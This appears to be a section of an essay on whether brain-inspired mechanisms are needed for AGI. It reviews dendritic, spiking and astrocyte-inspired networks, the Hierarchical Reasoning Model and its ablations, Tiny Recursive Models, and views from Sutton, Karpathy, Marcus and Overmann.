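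Scarce training data, poor touch sensors and clumsy hands are all simple explanations for why robots struggle with household work. The lack of a cerebellum-like mechanism might also explain it, but this is a more complicated explanation, and the people born without a cerebellum make it less likely, since they eventually learned to walk and do everyday tasks. AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, doesn't require motor skills, although many jobs do.

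### Adding dendrites, spikes and astrocytes

Another way to test the mechanism claim is to add a biological feature to an artificial network and see whether it helps. Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi (2025) did this with dendrites in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*. In their networks, each "dendrite" was a unit that received only a small part of the input image, and each "cell body" received signals only from its own dendrites.

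This arrangement needs far fewer connections. For an image of 784 pixels, a layer of 100 ordinary units, each connected to every pixel, has 78,400 weights. If each unit instead has ten dendrites that sample 16 pixels each, the layer has 17,000 weights, of which 16,000 connect pixels to dendrites and 1,000 connect dendrites to cell bodies. On several sets of small images, Chavlis and Poirazi's networks matched or beat ordinary ones with far fewer parameters, and were less prone to memorising their training examples. Their units also tended to respond to several categories of image, while units in the ordinary networks were more specialised.

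But the dendrites were ordinary artificial units, so the benefit came from connecting them differently. The images were also simple ones, such as digits and clothing, and nobody has shown a similar saving in a leading language model.

Abhiram Iyer and his colleagues (2022) used dendrites to reduce forgetting. Their network received a description c of the current task, and each unit had several dendrites with their own weights uⱼ for that description. The unit's output was

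(w·x + b) × σ(maxⱼ uⱼ·c)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A dendrite that matched the task let its unit respond strongly, and the network then silenced all but its most active units. Different tasks therefore used different, partly overlapping groups of units. Combined with a method for protecting important weights, the network learned 100 versions of a digit-recognition task in a row and still scored over 90% on average. In each version, the researchers had scrambled the pixels in a different way. Real continual learning is harder, because the tasks here came in separate blocks and the network knew during training which one it was doing.

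Spikes have mostly been useful for efficiency. In 2025 a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, an ordinary language model converted so that its units can communicate in spikes. The 7-billion-parameter version kept roughly 90% of the original model's performance after further training on about 150 billion tokens. Given an input of 4 million tokens, it began to answer more than 100 times as fast as an ordinary transformer. Most of that speedup came from a simpler form of attention rather than from the spikes, which the team added mainly to save energy.

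*RMAAT* (2025), by Md Zesun Ahmed Mia, Malyaban Bal and Abhronil Sengupta, describes a transformer with an astrocyte-inspired memory system for long inputs. The transformer reads an input in segments and carries a small set of memory values from one to the next. A factor based on simulated astrocytes determines how much of the memory to keep. On a standard set of tests with long inputs, the model was about as accurate as other efficient transformers and used less computer memory. Engineers had already built transformers that carry memory between segments, so astrocytes inspired only the rule for how much of it to keep.

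All four designs use biology to improve something, but none gives a network an ability that researchers have tried and failed to give ordinary networks. This is weak evidence against the mechanism claim, because researchers have tested these features only in small or converted models and may have left out what makes them powerful in a brain.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

It is also easy to credit biology for an improvement that has another cause. In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues, mainly at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, presented a small network in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They based it on three features of the brain: higher areas of cortex process more abstract information, these areas change more slowly than lower ones, and feedback lets them refine their answers.

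The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module for detailed computation and a slow one for planning. With x as the puzzle, z_L as the fast module's state and z_H as the slow one's, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every few steps

HRM reads its answer from the slow state. It can repeat the process from where it stopped, up to 16 times, and during training it receives a correction after each run. It sends errors back only through the last update of each module instead of through every step. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues argue that it is more like what a brain could do.

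HRM, which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM also solved hard Sudokus and mazes on which the language models in the comparison scored zero.

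The result attracted millions of views online, and ARC Prize tested which parts of the model were responsible for it. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published by ARC Prize, reports that HRM scored 32% on puzzles that nobody outside the organisation had seen, which was still impressive for its size. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though HRM used more computing power.

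Repeated refinement made a much larger difference. Letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and using eight runs instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained to refine its answers scored over 15 points higher even when it had to answer in a single run.

The model had also learned less about puzzles in general than one would expect from its score. Its training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% before. HRM identified each puzzle by a code number learned in training, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose examples it had not trained on. Ren and Liu later found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) that HRM could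 fail on a puzzle with only one unknown cell. They say this happens because its updates don't reliably settle on an answer and stay there.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed most of HRM's biological reasoning and much of the model. Jolicoeur-Martineau thought that HRM's designers had relied so heavily on arguments about the brain that it was hard to tell what helped and why. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network. She reinterpreted HRM's slow state as the model's current answer and its fast state as working notes, so the network alternates between improving its notes and revising its answer.

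TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM has. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, TRM scored 8% and HRM scored 5%. Tests on difficult Sudokus show how much each design choice mattered.

| Model | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
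| TRM with errors sent back only through the last updates | 56.5% |

Restoring HRM's shortcut for sending errors back, which its designers had defended partly as biologically plausible, hurt performance more than any other change. Nearly all the improvement over HRM in this comparison came from sending errors through the full cycle of updates, as ordinary backpropagation does. The two states also helped, so HRM's designers had found something useful even if their explanation for it was wrong.

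A year later Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, managed with one state after all. Each part of the state is a running average of the network's outputs:

s ← (1 − a) s + a × (new output)

The rate a ranges from 1, which keeps only the latest output, to 1/49. After 30 steps, a part with a rate of 1/7 keeps about 1% of an old value, while the slowest part keeps 54%. The model's answer comes only from the slower half. With the same number of parameters and computing power as TRM, the model solved 3.8 percentage points more Sudokus, and it scored 5.4 points above TRM's published result on ARC-AGI-1.

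This version brings back one of the brain features that inspired HRM, fast and slow processes working side by side. But Glass and colleagues explain the benefit without biology. They think the slow readout stops the network from memorising its training puzzles, because a passing guess can't reach the answer directly. Engineers had also spent years building networks with several timescales. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added a further level to HRM, TRM and a related model. They found no consistent advantage, but they trained on a single chip and hardly any version solved a whole puzzle, so they regard the question as open.

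The brain's feedback loops may well have been a good hint, because repeated refinement was the part of HRM that mattered most. But the biology didn't show which features were important. Finding that out took experiments that removed them one at a time, which is much easier to do to a network than to a brain.

### Who still expects neuroscience to be needed

Researchers who look to the brain for the next advance mostly point to learning and efficiency. Shankar and colleagues want AI to use spikes, learn throughout its life without forgetting, and connect language to a body. Overmann (2026) argues in *Creating Intelligence* that evolution optimised the brain for low energy use and continuous learning, which current AI lacks. He proposes a memory that represents each piece of information as a small set of active neurons and learns by switching connections on. Choosing 10 neurons out of 2,000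 gives about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sets.

Overmann believes cognition comes from large populations of neurons, not from the molecules inside each one, so he doesn't think engineers need to copy cells in detail. His view differs from the claim that dendrites or glia are indispensable. His design has not yet been tested on anything like the tasks that leading models perform.

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), is sceptical of language models for a different reason. He wants machines to learn continually from the results of their own actions, as animals do. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But the methods he recommends are general learning algorithms, and his remedy for networks that stop learning was to reset a few units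 at random.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied the following month that developers are building something more like ghosts than animals. Language models begin by imitating what people have written, which he regards as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. He accepts that the models lack important abilities, including continual learning, and that animals may suggest how to add them, but he doesn't conclude that a machine has to start from an animal's design.

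Marcus has long said that AI needs explicit symbols and models of the world, and he sees GPT-6 Astra as vindication. While playing ARC-AGI-3, the model wrote itself compact notes in an invented notation, such as "retract10 to2" for a step in moving one of a game's mechanisms. A trained network produced these symbols, though Marcus may still be right that symbols are essential. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to know how the network produced them. Marcus considers the key question to be how robust this ability is.

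Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Overmann accepts that combining current approaches may produce systems that pass tests of AGI based only on what a system can do. He objects to these tests because he thinks general intelligence is the ability to learn any new skill quickly, which children have before they know much.
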